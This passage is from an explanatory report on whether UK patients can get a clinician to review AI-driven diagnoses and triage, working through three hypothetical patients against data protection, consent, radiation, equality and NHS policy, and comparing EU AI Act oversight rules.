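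This is Ruth's position. The radiologist who signed off her X-ray looked at the image and had the training and authority to disagree with the software. The ICO's criteria set no minimum time for a review and do not require the reviewer to look at the image before the label. A hospital could plausibly say that a fifteen-second review at the end of a long shift met all the criteria. The radiologist might have followed the label and missed a shadow behind the heart, but a review can be meaningful in law even if it is open to automation bias.

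But if the radiologist approved a batch of results without opening the images, the approval would be a token gesture and Ruth would still have her right. The ICO has held this view for years. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) reports the ICO's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The ICO added that reviewers need the authority to override the system and confidence that they won't be penalised for doing so.

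Ruth would find it hard to prove that human involvement in her case was not meaningful, because she cannot see how long her image was open on a screen and the hospital makes the first judgement about its own staff. Organisations can get this wrong without meaning to. According to Arnold & Porter, the ICO found that many employers using automated recruitment tools were probably taking solely automated decisions, and that several did not know or did not acknowledge it. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Both documents cover more than health care, and clinicians' professional duties may make them more careful than recruiters. Even so, the ICO's advice to record what the human did matters greatly, because without a record neither Ruth nor the regulator can test the hospital's judgement.

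The gap also changes what hospitals gain from having a clinician sign off the software's recommendations. Suppose Dennis's hospital pays the extra £17 for a dermatologist to read every DERM case. The hospital no longer has to meet a condition under Article 22B or tell Dennis which factors the software relied on, and he loses the right to ask for human review. Most patients still benefit, because a dermatologist now looks at the moles of people who would never have asked. But if the dermatologist rushes the second read, patients lose that right and get very little in return.

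### Could the AI's label itself be the decision?

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a similar gap in lending in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions.

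The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted as a decision, companies could get round Article 22. The agency would then owe the woman no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked. The court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the individual invokes it.

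This reasoning could close the gap in Ruth's case. If radiologists draw strongly on the label "normal", the label is the decision, no human took part in producing it, and their later signatures do not remove her rights. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reads the judgment as an answer to "light touch" human involvement and suggests that its reasoning would carry over to health, although the example it gives is a health insurance score.

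The argument is weaker for a radiologist than for a bank, because the radiologist can check the label against the X-ray, whereas the bank had no means of checking the number it was given. High agreement also proves less in medicine. If radiologists accept 990 of every 1,000 "normal" labels, they may be deferring to the software, or the software may be right about nearly all of them. To tell which, Ruth's lawyers would need to know what radiologists do when the label is wrong. One of the court's main reasons was that SCHUFA was a separate company holding information the bank lacked. A hospital is responsible for its own use of the software, although it may not know how the software works either.

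The ruling does not bind UK courts. Under section 6 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, they need not follow CJEU decisions made after the Brexit transition ended on 31 December 2020, but they "may have regard" to them. The official notes to the Act confirm that this covers later CJEU decisions that are relevant to a case. How much weight such rulings deserve is unsettled. Lord Sales (2026), Deputy President of the UK Supreme Court, said in a lecture that interpreting the law inherited from the EU requires careful consideration of this question.

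Lawyers disagree about how much this ruling matters in the UK. Cloisters' barristers call it very persuasive and think a UK court should take a similar approach. Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, expected it to matter less once Parliament removed the general prohibition. Both were writing about an earlier bill that never became law, though its approach was close to that of the 2025 Act. Bristows' point applies less to health care, where a prohibition remains. A better reason to doubt the ruling's relevance is that the CJEU was interpreting a text that did not define "solely", whereas Article 22A now defines it by reference to human involvement.

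The Act still does not settle which step is the decision, and the ICO's draft is ambiguous. It defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion that may influence actions, which would cover a label on a scan. But in one of its examples, software flags an employee as repeatedly late, a manager reviews the data and then issues a warning, and the ICO treats the warning as the decision. On that approach, the radiologist's report is the decision in Ruth's case. An English court would probably agree, unless Ruth could show that radiologists at her hospital almost never departed from the label even when the image gave them reason to.

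### Consent and what patients must know

Outside data protection law, the law of consent comes closest to giving patients a right to know about AI. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a woman with diabetes that there was a 9 to 10% risk of her baby's shoulders becoming stuck during a vaginal birth. The shoulders did become stuck, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is *material* if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

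Dennis could argue that he would have attached significance to learning that no dermatologist would see his photographs, and that an appointment with one was a reasonable alternative. A later case, *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), makes the second argument harder. A cardiologist had not mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs to a patient with suspected inflammation around the heart, because she did not think them appropriate for him, and he died. The Supreme Court held that doctors decide which alternatives are reasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion would support their judgement. If ten treatments are possible and the doctor properly considers four reasonable, she need not discuss the other six. A dermatologist could likewise judge that a clinic appointment was not a reasonable alternative for a mole that accurate software had classified as benign.

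Both cases came from Scotland, but English courts apply them. Neither involved software, and they fit treatment better than diagnosis. Ruth agreed to the X-ray, and the label on the image added no physical risk. Her complaint is about the interpretation of the image. A patient who wins on consent gets compensation for negligence after suffering harm, which is of little use to someone who wants another person to look at a scan this week.

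Consent law also protects patients who refuse treatment more than those who request it. A competent adult can decline any treatment, but the Court of Appeal held in *R (Burke) v General Medical Council* (2005) that patients cannot insist on treatment their doctor considers clinically inappropriate. A patient who wants a second reading of a scan is asking the NHS to do something, so the protection for refusals does not help her.

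### The NHS Constitution and second opinions

The NHS Constitution for England sets out rights that patients have under other laws, along with pledges that the NHS aims to keep. The Health Act 2009 requires NHS bodies to have regard to it. The 2023 text includes a right to a professional standard of care from appropriately qualified and experienced staff, a right to information about tests and treatments, and a right to have a complaint acknowledged within three working days and properly investigated. It does not include a right to a second opinion. A patient discharged by software might rely on the reference to qualified staff, but that right concerns the overall standard of care and probably does not require a person to take every step.

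According to NHS advice to the public, patients have no legal right to a second opinion, although a healthcare professional will rarely refuse to refer them for one. The General Medical Council expects doctors to respect a patient's right to seek a second opinion, so a doctor must not obstruct the request, but another doctor does not have to provide the opinion. Ruth can ask her GP to query the X-ray report, and many GPs would, but she would depend on the GP's goodwill and on whether the radiology department had time.

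Hospital inpatients have a stronger safeguard in Martha's Rule, named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after her parents' concerns went unheeded. Patients, families and staff who think a patient is getting worse can ask a separate critical care team for a review within hours, whether or not AI was involved. The rule now operates in acute hospitals throughout England, but it is an NHS safety programme, not a statutory right. It would not help Ruth, Dennis or Hanif, because none of them is a hospital inpatient.

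### Why an X-ray needs a human reader

Because X-rays involve radiation, Ruth has one protection that Dennis lacks. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, known as IR(ME)R, require employers to make sure that someone records a clinical evaluation of the outcome of each exposure. The evaluation is a task for an *operator*, an adequately trained person whom the employer has authorised. On the natural reading, software cannot be an operator, so a hospital that let an AI system clear chest X-rays with no human evaluation would risk breaking the regulations, however accurate the system was. The same rule covers the CT scans that stroke software analyses.

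The regulations do not apply to MRI, ultrasound or photographs of skin, which use no ionising radiation. They also leave the quality of the evaluation largely to the employer's procedures. The evaluator can be a radiographer or another trained professional, who may see the AI's label first. The duty rests on the employer and its staff, and the Care Quality Commission enforces it in England. Ruth could report the hospital if she learned that nobody had evaluated her X-ray, but the regulations would give her no right to another reading if somebody had evaluated it badly.

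IR(ME)R requires a human evaluation in her case, so her result is not a solely automated decision, and the safeguards that data protection law provides for such decisions do not apply.

### Discrimination and unlawful decisions

The Equality Act 2010 matters most where software performs worse for some groups. If a hospital used a system that missed more cancers on darker skin, it might be discriminating indirectly, unless it could show that using the system was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Public bodies must also consider how their policies affect equality. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached this duty because it had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. An NHS trust that relied on a supplier's assurances about skin tone could face the same criticism. The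 likely result would be better testing or a human reader for the whole group, rather than a review for the one patient who complained.

Disabled patients may come closer to having an individual right to human review. Service providers must make reasonable adjustments when their usual methods put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. If Hanif had a learning disability and could not follow the app's questions, a phone call with a clinician might well be a reasonable adjustment. If so, he would be entitled to the call even if the app's advice was right.

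In a *judicial review*, a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. A patient might argue that a hospital had unfairly refused to hear from her, or that it had followed a rigid policy without considering her circumstances. In 1999 the Court of Appeal quashed a Lancashire health authority's policy on gender reassignment surgery, partly because its provision for exceptional cases was not genuine. A trust that refused every request to review an AI result, even when patients had new symptoms, could face a similar challenge.

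However, the court would normally tell the hospital to make the decision again lawfully, and the hospital could reach the same answer. The court would not interpret the scan itself. Claimants must act promptly and in any event within three months, they need the court's permission to proceed, and they may have to pay the other side's costs if they lose. Judicial review therefore suits a charity challenging a national policy better than a patient with a changing mole.

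### The three cases

| | Right to human intervention under Article 22C | Most useful other protection | What the patient can insist on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (chest X-ray, signed off by a radiologist) | Probably not, unless the sign-off was a token gesture or a court follows SCHUFA | IR(ME)R: a trained person must evaluate the image | A proper investigation of a complaint. She can request a second reading, but the NHS can decline |
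| Dennis (mole, discharged by software) | Very probably | Consent law, if a specialist appointment was a reasonable alternative | A human review within a month, though not expressly by a dermatologist |
| Hanif (stomach pain, advised by an app) | Uncertain: it depends on whether the advice was a significant decision | Equality law, if he is disabled and the app puts him at a disadvantage | Possibly a human review, but not that night |

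Whether Hanif has a right to human review could depend on the app's design. If a clinician read his answers and approved the advice before he saw it, he would lose any claim under Article 22C. He might still be safer, as long as the clinician had time to notice what the app had failed to ask.

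## How has UK health policy treated human review?

Health policy shapes how the NHS sets up the service, which largely determines whether Hanif can get a clinician to look again at the app's advice. Since 2018, ministers, regulators and NHS bodies have written a great deal about keeping people in charge of medical AI, mostly for organisations and staff, who are supposed to supervise the software on the patient's behalf. In 2023 the government adopted a principle that people should be able to contest harmful AI decisions, but it declined to create a right to do so.

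### A principle without a right

The Department of Health and Social Care published a code of conduct for data-driven health and care technology in 2018. The code had ten principles and no legal force, and its main audience was companies that wanted to sell to the NHS. Under the seventh principle, companies were expected to show what type of algorithm they were building, how they would validate it and "how it will be integrated into health and care provision". A company could answer by describing a radiologist who checks every scan. None of the principles dealt with patients who wanted to request a check themselves. In 2021 the department turned the code into a guide to good practice, which was also advisory.

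That year the government also considered removing the one legal right to human review that patients had, for reasons that had little to do with health care. The prime minister had asked a taskforce of three Conservative MPs for ideas on deregulation after Brexit. It recommended abolishing Article 22 of the UK GDPR, arguing that the article made automating routine work costly and impractical. The government consulted on the proposal in September 2021. Most respondents to the question opposed it, and in June 2022 ministers dropped it and said they would clarify the article instead. After two bills that never became law, this work led to the 2025 Act. Dennis's probable right to have a person look at his mole therefore comes from a general data law.

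The government came closest to a general right to review in March 2023, when it asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields. Under the fifth principle in the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, "contestability and redress", people affected by AI should, where appropriate, be able to contest a decision or outcome that "is harmful or creates material risk of harm". A missed melanoma creates such a risk, so a health regulator could have built a right to review on this principle.

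But the words "where appropriate" let regulators decide how much to require, and the government added that its approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage". It feared that rigid legal requirements would hold back innovation. It expected regulators to explain existing routes and take proportionate steps to let people contest AI outcomes.

In April 2024, the MHRA explained how it would apply the five principles in *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products*. It regulates products and has no power to reopen a patient's diagnosis. Anyone can report a problem with a medicine or device through its Yellow Card scheme. If Dennis found out that the software had missed a melanoma, his report might help the MHRA find a fault that affects other people, but nobody at the MHRA would examine his mole. The scheme also depends on people knowing about it, and respondents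 to the National Commission's call for evidence complained of underreporting and low awareness, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

The MHRA has also given manufacturers advice relevant to the quality of human review. In 2021 the MHRA and the American and Canadian regulators published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should focus on the performance of the "human-AI team" and not just the model in isolation. A manufacturer that followed this principle would test radiologists using its software, as well as the software alone. The principles are not binding, and NICE has struggled to find acceptable studies of professionals using stroke software, which suggests that manufacturers have often not done such tests.

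### Review as a safety control

In daily practice, NHS policy treats clinicians' review mainly as a way to control risk. NHS England expects organisations that introduce clinical software to follow the safety standard DCB0160, and manufacturers to follow a companion standard, DCB0129. Under DCB0160, a hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The officer oversees a log of what could go wrong with the software, how serious it would be, how likely it is and what the hospital does to prevent it.

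The log for Ruth's X-ray software might list the risk that it labels a lung cancer as normal, with a radiologist reading every image as the control. A careful officer would add that radiologists may follow the label, and would look for a further control, such as having them record an opinion before they see the label. The hospital could also list review on request as a control, because patients sometimes know something the image does not show. The standard leaves that choice to the hospital, and Ruth cannot use the standard to demand a second reading.

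NHS England took a similar approach to AI note-taking tools, also known as ambient scribes. In guidance published in April 2025, it told organisations that clinicians must check the tools' output before relying on it. It also said that tools that use generative AI to summarise conversations would probably count as medical devices.

The MHRA has since set a different boundary for device regulation. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, new MHRA guidance says that current device rules do not cover products intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes "for a clinician to review". The clinician's review thus appears to be part of the reason for regulating these products more lightly. If a GP approves a summary without reading it, the patient has neither a clinician's check nor the protection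 of device regulation.

The MHRA advises organisations that use such products to think carefully about the information and practices they need to use them safely. In *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an investigation into these tools in hospitals. It called them a good example of AI that is spreading before anyone fully understands its implications for patient safety.

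Care Quality Commission inspectors expect a GP practice that uses AI to have assessed the risks, to tell patients about the technology and to keep people responsible for overseeing it. The Commission's advice on this is not law, but it is based on regulations that require every registered provider to give safe care, manage its risks and run an accessible complaints system. The Commission can take action against providers that break these regulations. Patients can report a practice to the Commission, but it does not settle individual complaints, so Hanif could not use it to get the app's advice changed.

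In July 2025, ministers promised to make the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world in *Fit for the Future*, the 10 Year Health Plan for England. They described AI as a "trusted assistant" for doctors and nurses. That description implies that a clinician remains in charge, as Ruth's radiologist does. It fits the AI triage they promised for the NHS App in the same plan less well, because some patients may use that service without any clinician taking part.

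That September, a member of Parliament asked the government how it would ensure that this triage was accurate "for each patient". Zubir Ahmed, then a junior health minister, replied that the government was still developing its plans and would follow stringent clinical safety standards and carry out rigorous evaluation (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2025). Those measures show how well a tool works across many patients, but they do not give a patient whose triage is wrong a way to have it corrected.

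| Document | Legal force | Who has to act on it | What a patient can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct for data-driven technology (2018) | None | Developers and NHS buyers | Nothing directly |
| AI white paper (2023) | None: a statement of government policy | Regulators | Use whatever routes already exist |
| MHRA's AI strategy (2024) | None itself, though device regulations bind manufacturers | The MHRA and manufacturers | Report a faulty device |
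| Clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 | National standards that NHS England expects organisations to meet | Manufacturers and NHS organisations | Refer to them in a complaint |
| NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes (2025) | Guidance | NHS organisations and their clinicians | Ask for the tool to be turned off, where the provider allows it |
| Care Quality Commission's advice on AI in GP practices | Guidance on binding regulations | GP practices | Report a practice, without getting a ruling on the individual case |
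| 10 Year Health Plan (2025) | None: a political commitment | Ministers and the NHS in England | Nothing directly |

### When a hospital may drop the second read

NICE's guidance on DERM shows in more detail how policymakers decide whether human review is needed. In 2025 the NICE committee considered two AI systems for assessing moles and other skin lesions in patients whom GPs had referred with suspected cancer. It allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company and the NHS collect more evidence. The committee found too little evidence for the other system, Moleanalyzer pro, and restricted it to research.

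The committee compared the software with teledermatology, in which a dermatologist reviews photographs of the lesion remotely. In hospitals that already work this way, autonomous DERM replaces that review rather than a clinic appointment. Dennis therefore loses less than he might think, although no dermatologist will consider his case.

A dermatologist always reviews the lesions that DERM flags, so a hospital can drop second reads only for benign results. NHS England advises hospitals to keep these second reads for people with black or brown skin until the three years are over. For everyone else, a hospital can stop them once it is confident in how the system works locally.

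Confidence is a loose test, and justifying it takes many cases. If dermatologists at a hospital check 300 lesions that DERM has labelled benign and find no cancer, the true rate of missed cancers could still be as high as 3 in 300, or 1%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 checks with no missed cancers. This calculation also assumes that the dermatologists are right every time, although they work from the same photographs as DERM and may have seen its label.

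A hospital can draw on existing evidence, because the same version of DERM has already assessed many thousands of lesions elsewhere. Local checks are more useful for finding local problems, such as a nurse who takes blurred photographs or a clinic whose patients have unusual kinds of lesion. A hospital might well find those with a few hundred second reads, but it would learn much less about rare misses, for which NICE needs national data.

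The shortage of data is harder to solve for people with black or brown skin. Skin cancer is less common among them, so three years of use may produce few cases to test the software on. If DERM caught all of the first 30 cancers, its true miss rate in this group could still be about 10%. NICE may therefore have to decide in 2028 whether to continue the second reads with evidence little better than it had in 2025.

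The guidance does not oblige hospitals to offer DERM. The NHS has a legal duty to fund medicines that NICE recommends through its technology appraisals, but that duty does not cover early guidance of this kind. NICE can revise or withdraw the guidance if nobody collects the evidence it asked for.

Patients have a say only at the start, when the hospital asks for their consent. But nothing in NICE's approach prevents a hospital from giving them a say later. NICE routinely reminds clinicians that its guidance does not override their responsibility to decide what suits each patient, in consultation with that patient. A dermatologist who looked at Dennis's photographs at his request would therefore be acting within NICE's guidance.

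Offering second reads on request would also cost little. At the company's charge of £17 each, second reads of 2,000 benign results would cost £34,000. If a hospital instead provided them only to patients who asked, and one in twenty did, it would pay £1,700. NHS England has not proposed this middle option, perhaps because its advice treats the second read as a test of the software rather than a service to the patient.

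### What the National Commission recommended

The National Commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. They cover regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency. The Commission was an independent advisory body without statutory powers, as MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) explains, so its recommendations are not binding until ministers, regulators or NHS bodies act on them.

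In their foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the commission's chair, the eye doctor Alastair Denniston, and its deputy chair, the GP Henrietta Hughes, wrote that the public had challenged them to let AI and humans each do what they are good at. How to divide the work in Dennis's case is a difficult question, because people may not be better than software at judging a photograph of his mole but are probably better at finding out that he has been scratching it in his sleep.

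The Commission's main idea on oversight is to share the work more widely. Under its "shared-responsibility model", manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators would each have distinct duties. Contracts would specify who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Health departments would give hospitals tools for checking whether they are ready to use a particular product, and a collection of other hospitals' methods to learn from. The Commission also wants the MHRA to advise manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people use a device and what mistakes they make with it.

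Professionals seem to need this clarity, as Bone (2026) reports in *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*, an account of the Commission's findings for pharmacists. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, makes a good case for wider responsibility. It argues that a hospital has to ask whether a model is safe and whether the particular people using it are doing so safely, in that place and for that purpose.

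These measures could improve the conditions in which Ruth's radiologist works. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices after approval, which would catch some faults sooner. But monitoring can reveal a rise in errors without identifying the patients affected. For example, a hospital might learn that its software was missing four cancers in every 1,000 normal results instead of two, but not know which patients to call back.

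#### An expectation to be informed

The Commission recommended what the MHRA calls a "new expectation to be informed", a proportionate way to tell patients about AI in their care as the technology becomes more common. This would be weaker than a legal duty, and its effect would depend heavily on what counts as proportionate. A sentence on a hospital's website might be enough for software that reduces noise in an image, but it would be far too little for software that discharges people.

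Patients can miss a notice on a website. One surgery's website had a notice that patients could opt out of its AI note-taking tool, but nobody mentioned this at the appointment of a patient who later spoke to Healthwatch. The patient learned of the tool only afterwards, and would have kept some things from the GP had they known. To be useful to Dennis, a notice would have to come with his result, as the ICO already prefers for solely automated decisions. The Commission's proposal therefore matters more to patients like Ruth, because the rules on those decisions do not cover them.

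#### Redress after poor care

HTN quotes the recommendation that the Department of Health and Social Care should convene health organisations from England and the devolved authorities to ensure patients have access to redress, as the NHS adopts AI, if they receive care "that falls below what is reasonably expected".

Like a complaint, this would do little for Dennis, who wants somebody to look at his mole and is not alleging poor care. The wording also leaves out patients who get a wrong answer from a service that met every standard. A right to review would cover them if they asked in time.

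#### Whether patients could ask for a review

Neither the MHRA's announcement nor HTN's long account of the recommendations mentions a right for patients to have a clinician review an AI recommendation. Hughes, who is also the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, said the recommendations met patients' wishes to know when the NHS uses AI, for AI to support clinicians instead of replacing them, and for clear accountability if things go wrong. She did not list a way to have a result reviewed. Both sources are summaries, so one of the 44 recommendations might contain a narrower provision of this kind. But the MHRA and the trade press would usually put a new right for every NHS patient near the top.

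The explanatory leaflets that the MHRA published in October contain the closest thing to a right to clinician review. The MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), which introduces the leaflets, says the recommendations could give patients clearer information and better opportunities to raise concerns and have a say in how the NHS uses AI. A concern can lead to a review if the organisation that receives it sends the case to a clinician, but the organisation may instead just reply and record the concern.

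The Commission also wants the MHRA to introduce staged authorisation, which resembles NHS England's approach to DERM. Under this system, which the MHRA compares to learner drivers' L-plates, hospitals would first use a new AI model under close supervision, and the MHRA would loosen the restrictions as evidence of safety built up. If clinicians' review is among the early restrictions, it would end once there was enough evidence that the software was safe, just as second reads can with DERM. That makes sense when the purpose of review is to test the software, but patients who want a review because of something in their own case would still need one, however long the software had been in use.

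### The government's response

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. According to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), the response sets out delivery priorities and first steps for each. Denniston said in Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) that he was "delighted" and that the government had listened to the more than 12,000 people who shaped the report.

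Most of the dated commitments concern devices. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI products after approval. In 2027 it will consult on which software counts as a medical device and how to classify it by risk. It also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a scheme in which developers and regulators test ways of supervising AI products. This phase will test supervision after hospitals have started using the products. The full timetable is due by spring 2027 and will name a body responsible for each recommendation, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

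The consultation on classification may matter to patients because it could change who checks AI products. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices, known as Class I, declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. The Commission found that many AI products are in this class, so nobody understands their risks and benefits well. If the MHRA moved a symptom checker into a higher class, an outside body would have to examine the manufacturer's evidence before the NHS could use the checker. The examiners could ask what happens to a patient like Hanif when the advice is wrong, and whether the design assumes that a clinician will notice the error.

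The government has accepted a recommendation that the department bring the relevant organisations together on redress, which could produce anything from a leaflet about complaints to a fast route back to a clinician. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) describes the plan as UK-wide, so patients in Wales and Scotland would not have a separate set of rules. However, the devolved governments run their own complaints systems and would have to agree to change them. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has already issued guidance for NHS organisations on indemnity and liability, alongside the Commission's report.

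### Who has asked for a right to review

Patient groups and professional bodies have mostly asked for transparency, oversight and clearer duties. The Patients Association wants a public list of approved AI tools that explains what each one does, what its makers have tested it for and what its limits are (Digital Health, *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare*). With such a list, Dennis could find out whether anyone had tested DERM on moles like his. Healthwatch Birmingham and Solihull (2026) asked for clear accountability when AI influences a decision and for human safeguards, especially in higher-risk areas such as mental health.

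Professional bodies have concentrated on what their members need. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists particularly welcomed the Commission's support for monitoring devices once they are in use, which he thought would give doctors confidence in them. The president of the Royal College of Pharmacy wanted AI to support professional judgement without replacing it. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of doctors, nurses and other health workers, had already told the Commission in its *Response to the call for evidence by the National Commission* (2026) that both professionals and patients need to know what to expect of a clinician who uses AI. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, published principles for AI in 2024 that dealt largely with safety, training, staff and patient involvement, and clear legal liability.

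This emphasis is understandable. Doctors' organisations represent the people who would have to do the reviews, and a patients' right to review would create more work without adding doctors. The Royal College of Physicians also points out that most patients have data in several electronic records, even within a single organisation, so a reviewer might not see the whole history. Patient groups may prefer checks that cover everyone to a right that only confident people use, and their members' wish for human oversight is consistent with either.

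Parliamentarians have proposed rights that extend beyond health care. In 2024, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones introduced a private member's bill on public authorities' use of algorithms. It would have required authorities to assess the effects of automated systems before using them and to be open about how the systems work. It also provided for an independent dispute resolution service, which could have helped a patient with a serious grievance but would probably have been too slow for a patient who needed a changing mole checked. The bill did not become law.

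Peers also tried to strengthen the Data (Use and Access) Bill in the House of Lords by proposing amendments that spelled out what meaningful human involvement requires, such as a reviewer with the competence and authority to change the decision. If these had passed, Ruth could have relied on an Act of Parliament, rather than the regulator's draft guidance, to argue that a hurried sign-off was not enough. Ministers preferred to leave the details to that guidance and to regulations they could update as technology changed.

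Flexibility is a good reason for keeping a definition of human review out of an Act. Checking a label on an X-ray may require quite different steps from checking an AI system that talks to patients, and Parliament cannot amend the law for each new product. But flexibility is a weaker reason for not giving patients a right to ask for review, because ministers could put that right in an Act and leave the method of review to regulations, as Parliament has already done for solely automated decisions.

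## What have other countries put into law?

The UK's right to human intervention does not mention clinicians, but several laws abroad do. Most put a duty on a manufacturer, a hospital or an insurer, and few let a patient start a review. How much they would help someone like Ruth depends on who must review the AI recommendation and when, whether she can trigger the review, and what happens if nobody does it.

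### The EU's rules for people who oversee AI

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and most of its duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system.

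If Ruth lived in Lyon, the maker of her X-ray software would have to plan for a radiologist who trusts the label too much. The maker might list the kinds of tumour the software tends to miss, or hide the label until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. Article 14 allows any method that suits the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. It does not require a person to look at every case, so a hospital could probably let software discharge Dennis if a competent person monitored the service and could halt it.

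The same article has a stricter rule for recognising faces at a distance, which it does not extend to diagnosing cancer. Nobody may act on a face match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border control.

Article 26 covers the hospital, which the Act calls a *deployer*. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The logs could help an investigator find out whether a radiologist had really checked Ruth's image, which is hard to prove in England. But Article 26 does not entitle Ruth to see them.

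A manufacturer or hospital that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a large organisation, the limit is the higher of the two. Each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital may face no fine.

The EU has already relaxed a related duty. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires them only to take measures to support that knowledge. The Act still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

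### Which patients can ask for an explanation

Article 86 is the closest the AI Act comes to giving patients a right they can use against a hospital. It entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and most medical AI is classed as high-risk for a different reason. A patient whose cancer was missed may therefore be unable to use it, even though the case would seem to meet the other conditions easily.

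An AI system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications. It can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that is covered by the laws listed in Annex I and needs assessment by an outside body. Those laws include the EU's medical device regulations, which require an outside assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Ruth's X-ray software and Dennis's mole software would both be high-risk as products, so neither patient could rely on Article 86 unless the software also had a use listed in Annex III.

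Annex III has three main entries on health:

- systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending ambulances, or triage patients in emergency health care;
- systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care;
- systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

Hanif has the best case of the three. If his app counts as emergency triage, he could ask why it told him to stay at home. The app's maker might answer that the app handles everyday complaints and sends emergencies elsewhere. Dennis's lawyer could argue that the software decided his eligibility for a specialist service, but the argument is weak because the software assessed his mole, not his entitlement to care. Ruth has no plausible argument, because patients could demand an explanation if an AI system raised their health insurance premium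 but not if it missed their lung cancer.

Some AI systems are medical devices and also have a use listed in Annex III. The European Union's amending regulation confirms this by specifying which assessment their manufacturers should follow. Triage software in an emergency department should therefore come under Article 86 even though it is a medical device.

Even where Article 86 applies, it provides an explanation but not a new review of the case, and it sets no deadline. The separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them is also limited to systems listed in Annex III. France has partly filled this gap. Since 2021, French health professionals who use a device based on machine learning have had to make sure that the patient knows about the device and the interpretation it produced.

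The UK's former rule came from Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which still restricts solely automated decisions throughout the EU. That makes Article 22 more useful than the AI Act to a patient in Dennis's position.

### A timetable that keeps moving

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026 and to products a year later. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because the technical standards that manufacturers need were late. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so patients probably cannot use it before December 2027.

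Software already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its maker substantially modifies it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not been modified. A public hospital in Lyon could therefore use today's X-ray software for more than three years without the software meeting Article 14.

Medical devices may be removed from this part of the Act before its rules apply to them. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving the device regulations from Section A of Annex I to Section B. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act to apply them. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, had hoped the July amendments would combine the two sets of rules. It reports that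 the member states' governments insisted on keeping both, and that the industry has turned to the revision of device law instead.

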